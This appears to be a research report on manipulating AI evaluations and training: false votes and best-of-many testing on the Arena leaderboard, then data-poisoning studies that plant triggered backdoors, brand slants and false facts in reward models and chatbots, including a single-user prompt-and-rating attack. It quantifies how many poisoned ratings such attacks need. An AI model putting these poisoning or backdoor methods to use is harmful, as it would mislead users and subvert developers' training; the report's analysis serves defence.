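Arena has grown since these simulations. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is about 50 times as many votes as the researchers used, but it doesn't make the text leaderboard 50 times as hard to move.

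By January 2026, LMArena had counted 50 million votes across text, vision, web development, search, video and images, but most of them belong to rankings other than text. The text leaderboard held 6,820,793 votes on 10 June, according to Arena. The 9.2 million votes that Arena listed on 22 November are about five and a half times the number in the simulations.

Even that increase does little to protect the leading models, because newcomers keep replacing them. The top five models in the simulation had between 14,514 and 77,509 votes each, and the top ten in Arena's recent table had between 4,273 and 84,375. The number of false votes needed to move a model depends mainly on how many votes it already has, so the simulated figures for the top of the leaderboard are probably still about right, though the newest leaders may be easier to move than any model in the simulation.

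An attacker now has to go through more battles to find the target model. If all 427 models on the November list were equally likely to appear, a given model would be in about one battle in 214, instead of one in 65. Getting the 570 false wins for Meta's model would then take about 122,000 battles. The true figure could be much lower, because the site favours new models and any retired models no longer appear in battles.

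Models may also be harder to recognize, because the November top ten contained several closely related ones, including three versions of Claude Fable. Neither team tested whether word counts can separate models that similar. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly when they compared the target with a larger pool, but that pool was still far smaller than today's. Some confusion between a company's models would be tolerable to a gambler who wants to promote the company, but not to someone trying to put one version above another.

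Between the June and November counts, the text leaderboard gained about 14,700 votes a day. An attacker who spread 3,127 votes over a month would add about 100 a day, less than 1% of the daily total. Spreading 20,000 votes over the same month would add nearly 670 a day, or about 4.5%. Neither campaign would stand out in the site's overall traffic, so defenders have to check individual accounts and votes on particular models. Login requirements and limits on each account would also make these totals harder to reach.

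In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model an automated rating while human votes accumulate (Arena, 2026). This could help detect false votes while a model has few votes and its position is easiest to move, since a large difference between the automated rating and the early votes would be a reason to investigate. The difference would not prove that the votes were false, because people may sincerely prefer answers that score poorly on an automated test.

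The simulations don't apply to Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web search and a command line. It doesn't use head-to-head votes. As Arena described the method at its launch in June 2026, the site assigns a model to each session at random and compares its results with the average across models. The overall score combines five measures:

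- whether the user approves or disapproves of the finished task
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- whether the user accepts the agent's response to a correction
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

A dishonest user can directly falsify the first three measures. The last two come from the agent's own actions, so the user could influence them only by setting tasks that make errors more or less likely. Someone who only clicked the approval button would influence one of the five measures.

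Suppose a model has 2,000 rated tasks and users approve of 60% of them. By the formula above, about 51 false approvals would raise that figure to 61%. If the five measures have equal weight, the overall score would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. That could change the model's rank if the next model is close enough, but no published simulation has tested this.

Timing also matters more for agents than for chat, because Arena gives recent agent sessions more weight to keep up with changes in the models and tasks. The influence of false feedback would fade after a campaign ended, but a burst just before a product launch or the close of a betting market would have more effect than the same amount spread over several months.

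## How developers raise their rank with genuine votes

A developer can raise its rank on a leaderboard without false votes. It can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, train on conversations from the leaderboard's site, or enter a special version tuned to voters' tastes.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Visitors vote on them as usual, and the developer sees the scores privately before choosing which version to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how companies used this option, using records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

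Because LMArena leaves private models out of the data it releases, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all from the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Including the separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes answer this question incorrectly. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard.

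Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point is worth about 7 leaderboard points. After 1,000 votes, chance gives a model's win rate a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 leaderboard points. More generally:

standard error of a score ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

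For the recent leader, which had 4,273 votes, this gives a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, which matches the margin Arena listed.

If a developer tests several equally good versions, the highest score will on average exceed their true score by a multiple of the standard error. This multiple depends on the number of versions and can be calculated by assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

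| Equally good versions tested | Multiple of the standard error | Average gain with 1,000 votes each | Average gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

With the top 15 models only 34 points apart in November 2026, a gain of 22 points could move a model up several places.

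LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, though a summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points from ten. For a 50-point gain, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck would produce at 1,000 votes. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the spread of scores chosen for the simulation determined the result, and that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between versions.

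The distinction matters because new votes after the release gradually remove the part of a score that came from luck, but not the part that came from a better model. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each version gets 1,000 votes, which adds sampling error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The measured scores will then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 11²), or about 19 points, and the highest will on average be 37 points above the true average. About 24 of those points reflect a better model and 13 are luck.

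LMArena sees nothing wrong with the lasting part of the gain, because it thinks benchmarks should help developers find their best model. This defence is good if all developers test about equally. But if one company enters the best of 27 versions and another enters the only one it tested, the first can rank higher even when its models are worse on average.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained from luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

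LMArena had first answered publicly that it publishes scores only for the models that companies release. This disappointed Willison, because a company can look at all the scores before deciding which version to release.

### Training on the platform's conversations

Private testing also gives developers more data. Cohere raised the share of the site's prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three versions instead of one. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. On their busiest days, individual models from these two companies appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

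Old prompts are useful because people repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

To measure what a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using an AI model as the judge. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The paper's summary reports the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase would be worth about 200 leaderboard points if human voters agreed with the AI judge.

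LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result does not show a gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one that has trained on similar prompts. The 200 points therefore suggest that the data helps, but they are not a reliable forecast of the gain on the live leaderboard.

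It is also unclear whether the training taught the model to please Arena's voters or made it better at conversation. Singh and colleagues cite its scores of 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as evidence that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU doesn't test conversation, so chat prompts from another service would have been a better check.

### The dispute over equal treatment

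LMArena said that open models had received 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because they count different sets of models. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and listed open-weight models, such as Llama, separately at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from university labs, and inferred that only some developers knew they could test several at once.

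The paper called this an unstated policy. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that a future version of them would explicitly allow developers to test multiple variants of a model, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 LMArena models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena largely accepted this criticism and now keeps a public list of retired models.

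### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In an announcement reproduced by Willison, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. That version was customised for human preference and differed from the one people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025).

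LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Al-Dahle denied an allegation that Meta had also trained its models on test questions.

The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models in that part of the list had similar scores. Even so, Meta had advertised its new model with a score that the downloadable version could not match. LMArena responded by tightening its rules on which versions can appear on the leaderboard.

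### Adjusting scores for style

LMArena already had a partial remedy, called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

probability that the first model wins = σ(first model's strength − second model's strength + effect of style differences)

The program estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together, using the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. To compare lengths, it divides the difference by the total, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescales the result so that the effects of different features are comparable.

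Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Being one unit longer on the rescaled measure adds about 43 leaderboard points, so if two models are equally strong, the one with the longer answer should win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS adjusted for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

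Some answers are longer because they explain more, so style control may penalise a model for being helpful. Developers can also exploit any feature that it doesn't measure. Style control lowered the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth.

Later that month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and emotional tone to the calculation. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell noticeably in the adjusted ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emojis had almost no effect once the calculation included tone and length, so Maverick's emojis probably did not win it votes.

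Surge AI considers such corrections hopeless because the votes are so poor. Its staff reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. One voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan is nearly twice as large. Surge sells data from paid human annotators, so it profits if developers stop trusting volunteers' votes.

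The 52% figure is hard to interpret. Surge's reviewers agreed with the voters no more often than chance, since two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time. But the voters can't all be choosing at random, because that would give every model roughly the same score, and Arena's scores differ by hundreds of points. Either the voters consistently reward something that Surge doesn't value, or the 500 votes included unusually many close or mistaken ones. The cake-pan vote is clearly wrong, but it doesn't show how common such votes are.

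Arena still uses style control, and its 2026 leaderboard dataset includes the text, vision, search and document rankings with and without it. In August 2025 the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for search, because style affects votes differently in search. Polymarket bets on the best AI model are also settled by unadjusted scores, so a developer that tunes its model's style can still influence the payouts.

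### The rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* (October 2026 version) explicitly allows developers to test multiple unreleased versions of a model if the site has room. Each version runs under its own code name until it has enough votes for a stable score or the developer withdraws it. Arena then privately gives the developer the results, along with conversation data from the tests to help improve the model, so developers can still train on the platform's data.

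If the developer later releases a version it has tested, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, a label it introduced in September 2025. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had proposed requiring 2,000 new votes whenever a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, but the current policy gives no number.

If a model gains 22 points by luck from 1,000 votes before release, and those votes continue to count, 2,000 new votes would reduce the gain to about 7 points. Arena could eliminate the gain by counting only votes cast after release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it didn't explain why.

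Other rules address the problem with Maverick. A ranked model must be available to the public, and Arena removes it if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. A developer can list a model up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. A company could probably still enter a version tuned to voters' tastes, as long as it released that version alongside its main model and kept both available.

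Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. The October policy includes neither rule, and it doesn't require developers to disclose how many versions they tested. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a new model's score is from the only version its developer tested or the best of 27.

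## How many poisoned ratings move a reward model

Unlike a false vote on a leaderboard, which changes a score directly, a false rating in a training set affects users only after one or more rounds of training, and may lose much of its influence in the process. The number of false ratings an attacker needs therefore depends on the result they want. It is easiest to make a reward model score some responses wrongly. Changing the chatbot trained with that reward model usually takes more false ratings, and changing what it tells ordinary users can take far more.

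Most experiments test attacks that wouldn't affect ordinary users. They plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret word or phrase called a trigger. Backdoors are convenient to study because a researcher can add the trigger to a prompt and see whether the answer changes. A backdoor could help someone get dangerous instructions from a chatbot that normally refuses to give them, but it would be useless to a supplement company because its customers will never type the trigger.

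### Spoiling the reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator. They used the part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, in which annotators had tried to provoke harmful responses and then marked the less harmful of two, a total of 42,537 preference pairs. In a random selection of these pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response became the preferred one. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

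Without poisoned data, the smaller reward model scored the safer response higher in 73.3% of test pairs with the trigger. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the training pairs, or about 212, this fell to 42.5%, so the model now scored the harmful response higher slightly more often than the safer one. At 10% poison, accuracy fell to 27.2%, which means the model scored the harmful response higher about as often as it had originally done for the safer one. Two-thirds of the total fall from 73.3% to 27.2% had already occurred at 0.5% poison.

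Accuracy on prompts without the trigger was 73.1% before the poisoning and 74.5% after, so an operator who tested the reward model only on those prompts would have found nothing wrong. The larger model was no safer. Its accuracy on trigger prompts fell from 76.3% to 45.1% at the same poisoning rate.

### Changing the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train chatbots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. The backdoor appeared in the chatbots only when the poisoning rate reached 5%, or about 2,130 pairs, ten times as many as it took to spoil the reward model.

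One reason is that the attacker has less control at this stage, because the chatbot writes its own responses and has to produce a harmful one before the reward model can reward it. Trigger prompts are also rare at low poisoning rates, so the chatbot gets few chances to learn from them. A rate of 3% was enough when the researchers ran PPO over the prompts twice or when they poisoned only prompts about murder, although in the second case the backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

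Attacks on DPO, which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a reward model, needed about as much random poisoning as attacks on PPO in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random from the same dataset, DPO attacks needed 4% to 5% of the pairs and PPO attacks needed at least 4%. DPO's reputation for being easier to poison comes partly from the paper's contrast between that PPO figure and the 0.5% needed for DPO, which is misleading because the 0.5% was carefully selected.

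To select the pairs, they first trained a copy of the chatbot on clean data, then reversed the pairs on which that copy most strongly favoured the correct response. This works because a reversed label causes the largest correction in training when the model strongly favours the other response. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers to trigger prompts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.42 with 212 selected pairs and 2.26 with 212 random ones, and it took about 1,700 random pairs to reach 3.43. According to *SAFER* (2025), an attack by Wu and colleagues that selected its targets in a similar way needed to flip only 0.3% of labels.

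Few users could do this, because it requires the developer's training data, a close copy of the model and the power to reverse other people's labels. Using a different model to choose the pairs may not work, because the most influential pairs vary by model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) is the widest comparison of models. The researchers tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, or about 4,820. They added a trigger to each prompt and had another model rewrite the preferred response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. When the trigger was present, mentions rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point in one model and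 82 points in another.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion. The choice of trigger could matter even more. With Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the rise was 6 points when the trigger was an everyday question and 94 when it was an out-of-place phrase.

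Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, with r as the poisoned share of the dataset, they fitted this formula:

ln(share of responses that mention Tesla) = 143.37 × r − 7.41

The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. But its formula gives mentions in only 0.07% of responses at 0.1% poison, barely above the 0.06% without any. The rate rises to 0.25% at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. This steep rise is the more useful warning for an operator, because a campaign with little visible effect may need only a few more ratings to succeed.

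These experiments are now old, and most of their models were small even at the time. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, repeated this kind of attack on newer models, though none had more than 8 billion parameters. They used the same part of HH-RLHF as Rando and Tramèr. On the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs (about 850) and nothing else made the backdoor work every time. Poisoning only the reward model had no meaningful effect on the chatbot after PPO, even at a rate of 5%.

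That second result conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's. They also put poisoned examples into supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, but they said the attack worked without this. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, about 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples had no lasting effect by themselves, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. The backdoor did work when those examples were combined with a 5% poisoned reward model. With DPO, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples cut the number of poisoned pairs needed to 425 or fewer. An operator who uses the same public feedback to choose fine-tuning examples and to train a reward model therefore gives an attacker access to both stages.

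A model can also learn a false preference without acting on it much. In a DPO test with 10% poisoned pairs, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that two models learned to favour the attacker's response in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. On new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other. This may be because DPO rewards a model for making one response more probable than another, even if both remain improbable.

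### Changing what ordinary users see

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that a seller or a political campaign might want to use. They tried to make a chatbot mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, in a positive or negative light without any trigger. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs to about 44,000 from HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to about 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from votes on Reddit. In most of the added pairs, the preferred response was one that another model had written to include the name.

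The poisoned reward models scored these responses above the original preferred ones 80% to 95% of the time, on average across the names. The researchers then trained a chatbot in three rounds. In each round, they had it write 32 responses to each prompt and trained it on the highest-scoring one. They counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of responses, and 18 of 24 attacks met that standard.

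Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. On HH-RLHF, each of the six names got favourable mentions in at least 95% of responses. Such a chatbot would praise Coca Cola in answers about unrelated subjects, so users would notice quickly. A patient attacker would want the mentions only where they fitted, but Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test this.

Making a chatbot more harmful in general, again without a trigger, is much harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the pairs, or 10,600, even when they selected the most influential ones. With random pairs, they had to poison 50% to get the same effect.

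The table converts the main results into numbers of ratings, counting each poisoned pair as one rating. Baumgärtner and colleagues added their pairs to the dataset, while the others altered existing pairs. The counts for Sanderson and colleagues assume that they used all 42,537 pairs.

| Result | Source | Pairs in dataset | Share poisoned | Number poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model favours harmful responses after a trigger | Rando and Tramèr | 42,537 | 0.5% | 212 |
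| Chatbot gives harmful responses after a trigger (PPO) | Rando and Tramèr | 42,537 | 5% | 2,130 |
| No meaningful effect on chatbot from poisoning the reward model alone (PPO) | Sanderson and colleagues | 42,537 | 5% | 2,130 |
| Chatbot gives harmful responses after a trigger (DPO, random pairs) | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 42,537 | 4–5% | 1,700–2,130 |
| Same, with pairs selected using a copy of the model | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 42,537 | 0.5% | 212 |
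| Chatbot always gives harmful responses after a trigger (DPO, Qwen3 1.7B) | Sanderson and colleagues | 42,537 | 2% | 850 |
| Chatbot mentions a name after a trigger, with large differences between models | Fu and colleagues | 160,800 | 3% | 4,820 |
| Chatbot usually promotes or criticises a name, no trigger | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 44,000 | 4.6% | 2,000 |
| Same, on Reddit data | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 349,000 | 1% | 3,500 |
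| Chatbot becomes more harmful in general, no trigger | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 42,537 | 25% | 10,600 |

### Share or absolute number

These figures are hard to apply to a larger dataset. In a set of a million pairs, 0.5% would be 5,000 false ratings, which would take an organised campaign, but one determined person could supply 212 if that number were still enough. Most of the experiments don't show whether the share or the number of false ratings matters, because they used a dataset of fixed size, where the two rise together.

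The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters, not just their share of the data, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The study covered pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

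They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. To make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama 3.1 8B and harmful requests, they fitted a formula in which n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

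By this formula, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. Lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

The explanation is that poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while unrelated clean examples don't push it back. A very simple reward model makes this exact. Suppose it adds a bonus of w points to any response that mentions Tesla, and the two responses in each pair are otherwise equally good. A pair in which neither response mentions Tesla has no effect on w. Among the pairs in which exactly one does, suppose raters preferred the mention in k and rejected it in h. The bonus that best fits their choices is then:

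w = ln(k / h)

This formula doesn't include the size of the dataset. Fu and colleagues found Tesla mentioned in 56 preferred and 53 rejected responses in HH-RLHF. If no pair mentions Tesla in both responses, raters preferred the response that mentioned it 51% of the time, and adding 24 false ratings in Tesla's favor would raise that to 60%.

For a broad slant, such as making the chatbot more cautious, nearly every honest rating is relevant, because one response is more cautious than the other in nearly every pair. If honest raters were evenly split, raising their apparent preference for caution from 50% to 60% would take about 40,200 false ratings, or a fifth of the dataset after they were added.

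If the dataset grew tenfold and honest ratings of Tesla mentions grew with it, the attacker would need about 240 false ratings instead of 24, but if all the new data was about other things, 24 would still be enough. The attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the relevant ratings. With a secret trigger, there are no relevant honest ratings, so the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. This would explain why Souly and colleagues found a near-constant number of poisoned examples, and why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison a quarter of the dataset to make a chatbot more harmful in general.

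The formula is only a guide, because a real reward model doesn't learn each feature separately. For example, honest ratings that favour relevant answers would lower the score of a response that brought up Tesla for no reason.

Souly and colleagues did not test what happens when opposing data grows. In their fine-tuning tests with harmful requests, they always used equal numbers of poisoned examples and examples of the model refusing such requests, and increased only the harmless, unrelated data. They also tested only attacks that rely on triggers and used no preference pairs, so applying their result to reward models is an extrapolation.

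One of their tests suggests that opposing examples are effective at weakening a backdoor. They poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models with 90 or 180 examples to make them answer in German after a trigger, then trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these opposing examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In a separate test on Llama, with the poison at the beginning of training, removing the backdoor almost completely took around 100,000 unrelated examples.

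Theoretical work also gives reasons to doubt that a small, constant number is always enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that misleading this kind of training may require adding many poisoned preferences. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which clean and poisoned samples compete directly. If a share ε of the samples is poisoned, each thing to be learned receives on average ε poisoned samples for every 1 − ε clean ones, however large the dataset. To keep that ratio in this model, an attacker has to add more poison as the clean data grows.

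Rando and Tramèr believe that the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount, because two rounds of PPO at 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one round at 5%, even though the chatbot was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. But the two rounds repeated the same prompts, and training on 1,280 prompts twice may have less effect than training on 2,130 different ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues' results suggest that the amount matters more. Their Reddit dataset was eight times the size of their HH-RLHF one, yet 1.75 times as many poisoned pairs had a similar final effect on the reward model. This comparison isn't clean either, because even the unpoisoned reward model favoured the planted responses 65% of the time on the Reddit data, compared with 22% on HH-RLHF.

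The share of false ratings also matters because a developer may train on only a sample of its ratings. If it picks one million of 100 million ratings at random, an attacker would have to submit about 25,000 false ratings to get 250 into the training set. Balancing the sample can change this calculation. Han and colleagues raised hearts from 0.1% of messages to 10% of their million examples. For false hearts to make up 0.5% of such a dataset, 5,000 of its 100,000 hearts would have to be false. If the developer picked the hearts at random, the attacker would have to submit about 5% of all hearts.

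An operator can therefore learn more by counting the honest ratings on each topic an attacker might target than by estimating the overall poisoning rate.

### What the attackers could control

Most of these experiments gave the attacker more power than an ordinary user. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up button can only reward what the chatbot has already written. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker supplied finished responses along with the labels, and some of those responses also went into supervised fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues' attacker rewrote preferred responses and added triggers to existing prompts. Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write whole training examples. These assumptions fit a dishonest contractor, someone who uploads a poisoned dataset for developers to download, or a user of a product that trains on users' own corrections.

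Rando and Tramèr's attacker was closer to a user, because they could write a prompt and choose between two responses but could not write the responses. But the responses came from a model without safety training, so at least one was often harmful. A released chatbot would probably refuse most of the same requests, and when both responses are refusals, the attacker has no harmful response to reward.

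Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the chatbot already mentioned the chosen name in more than about 5% of its responses. A well-known brand might be mentioned that often in answers about its kind of product, but an obscure one would not. An attacker could try to get round this by writing prompts that lead the chatbot to say what they want, as the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study did.

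## What one user can teach a model with prompts and ratings

The weakest attacker worth planning for has one ordinary account. They can write prompts and rate the model's answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they can't edit the answers or change other people's ratings.

Hilel and colleagues found that a single user can sometimes change what a model tells other people by prompting it and rating its replies, though mostly in multiple-choice tests. They reported this in *LLM Hypnosis*, which they released in 2025 and later revised for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It would be reasonable to expect less harm, since a user can reward only what the model already says. If an odd prompt gets the model to say something false, a thumbs-up would seem to teach it only how to respond to that prompt.

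### How the attack works

The attacker's prompt gives the model a false statement and an ordinary one, and tells it to pick one at random. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the model picks the false statement, or a thumbs-down when it picks the ordinary one. Each rating looks like any other, but someone who read the prompt would see that the prompt dictated the answer.

The random choice is important. Suppose the model gives the false statement with probability p. The attacker can reward it in a share p of attempts, and each reward has an effect roughly proportional to 1 − p, because training can hardly raise a probability that is already close to 1. So for one attempt:

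average effect ∝ p × (1 − p)

Each attempt has the most effect when p, the chance that the model repeats the false statement, is 50%. When p is 99% or 1%, each attempt has only 4% of that effect. Ordering the model to repeat a falsehood would therefore teach it very little, even if it obeyed.

Hilel and colleagues measured how often three models produced the false statement in response to such a prompt. Zephyr-7B did so 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and GPT-5 43%. By the formula, even the 68% rate gives 87% of the maximum effect. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, but its result shows that the first half of the attack can work on a large commercial chatbot. The researchers could not test the second half on GPT-5 because they had no way to train it on the ratings.

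The attacker also needs the effect to carry over to other people's conversations. Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so a statement that becomes more probable in one conversation can become more probable in others on the same subject. To encourage this, one version of the attack included the question that ordinary users would ask.

### False claims in multiple-choice tests

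In the main tests, Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained with KTO, the method that learns directly from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Of the 2,000 ratings in the training set, 200 (10%) were poisoned. A program assembled the rated conversations, so no one had to rate them by hand.

Some attacks tried to teach the model an invented fact, such as the existence of a jungle animal called a Wag. Others tried to teach it false financial news, such as a 9% drop in the S&P 500 share index in one day. A third kind tried to make it write insecure code, which connected to a website without checking the certificate that proves the site is genuine.

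The researchers asked the trained model to choose between poisoned statements and ordinary ones. It chose the invented fact 51% of the time after the basic attack and 65% after the version that included the users' question, up from 5% before the attack. For false news, Hilel and colleagues reported a rate of 86.7% with the second version. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on standard benchmarks would have seen no sign of the attack.

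Adding honest data diluted the effect less than might be expected. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning, a rise of 39 percentage points. The clean ratings came from a general-purpose dataset and probably contained little about the same news, which fits the earlier point that an attacker competes only with the honest ratings on their topic.

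These results are less alarming than they look because the test reused some of the false statements that training had rewarded. Hilel and colleagues interpret the model's choices as evidence that it had absorbed the claims, but it may partly have been responding to familiar wording.

The other reason is the learning rate, which was five times as high in the multiple-choice experiments as in the open-ended ones. The researchers lowered it for the open-ended experiments to stop the model from collapsing under KTO. A developer would have to avoid that collapse too, so the lower rate is probably closer to what would be used to train a released chatbot. Souly and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that the learning rate matters a lot, since they needed more than four times as many poisoned examples when it was lower.

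### What the model said when asked openly

Most people ask a chatbot an open question instead of giving it a list of statements to choose from. For these tests, the researchers asked questions such as what a Wag is and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 for repeating a false claim and again for subtler influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The combined score was:

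poison score = 0.7 × explicit score + 0.3 × subtle score

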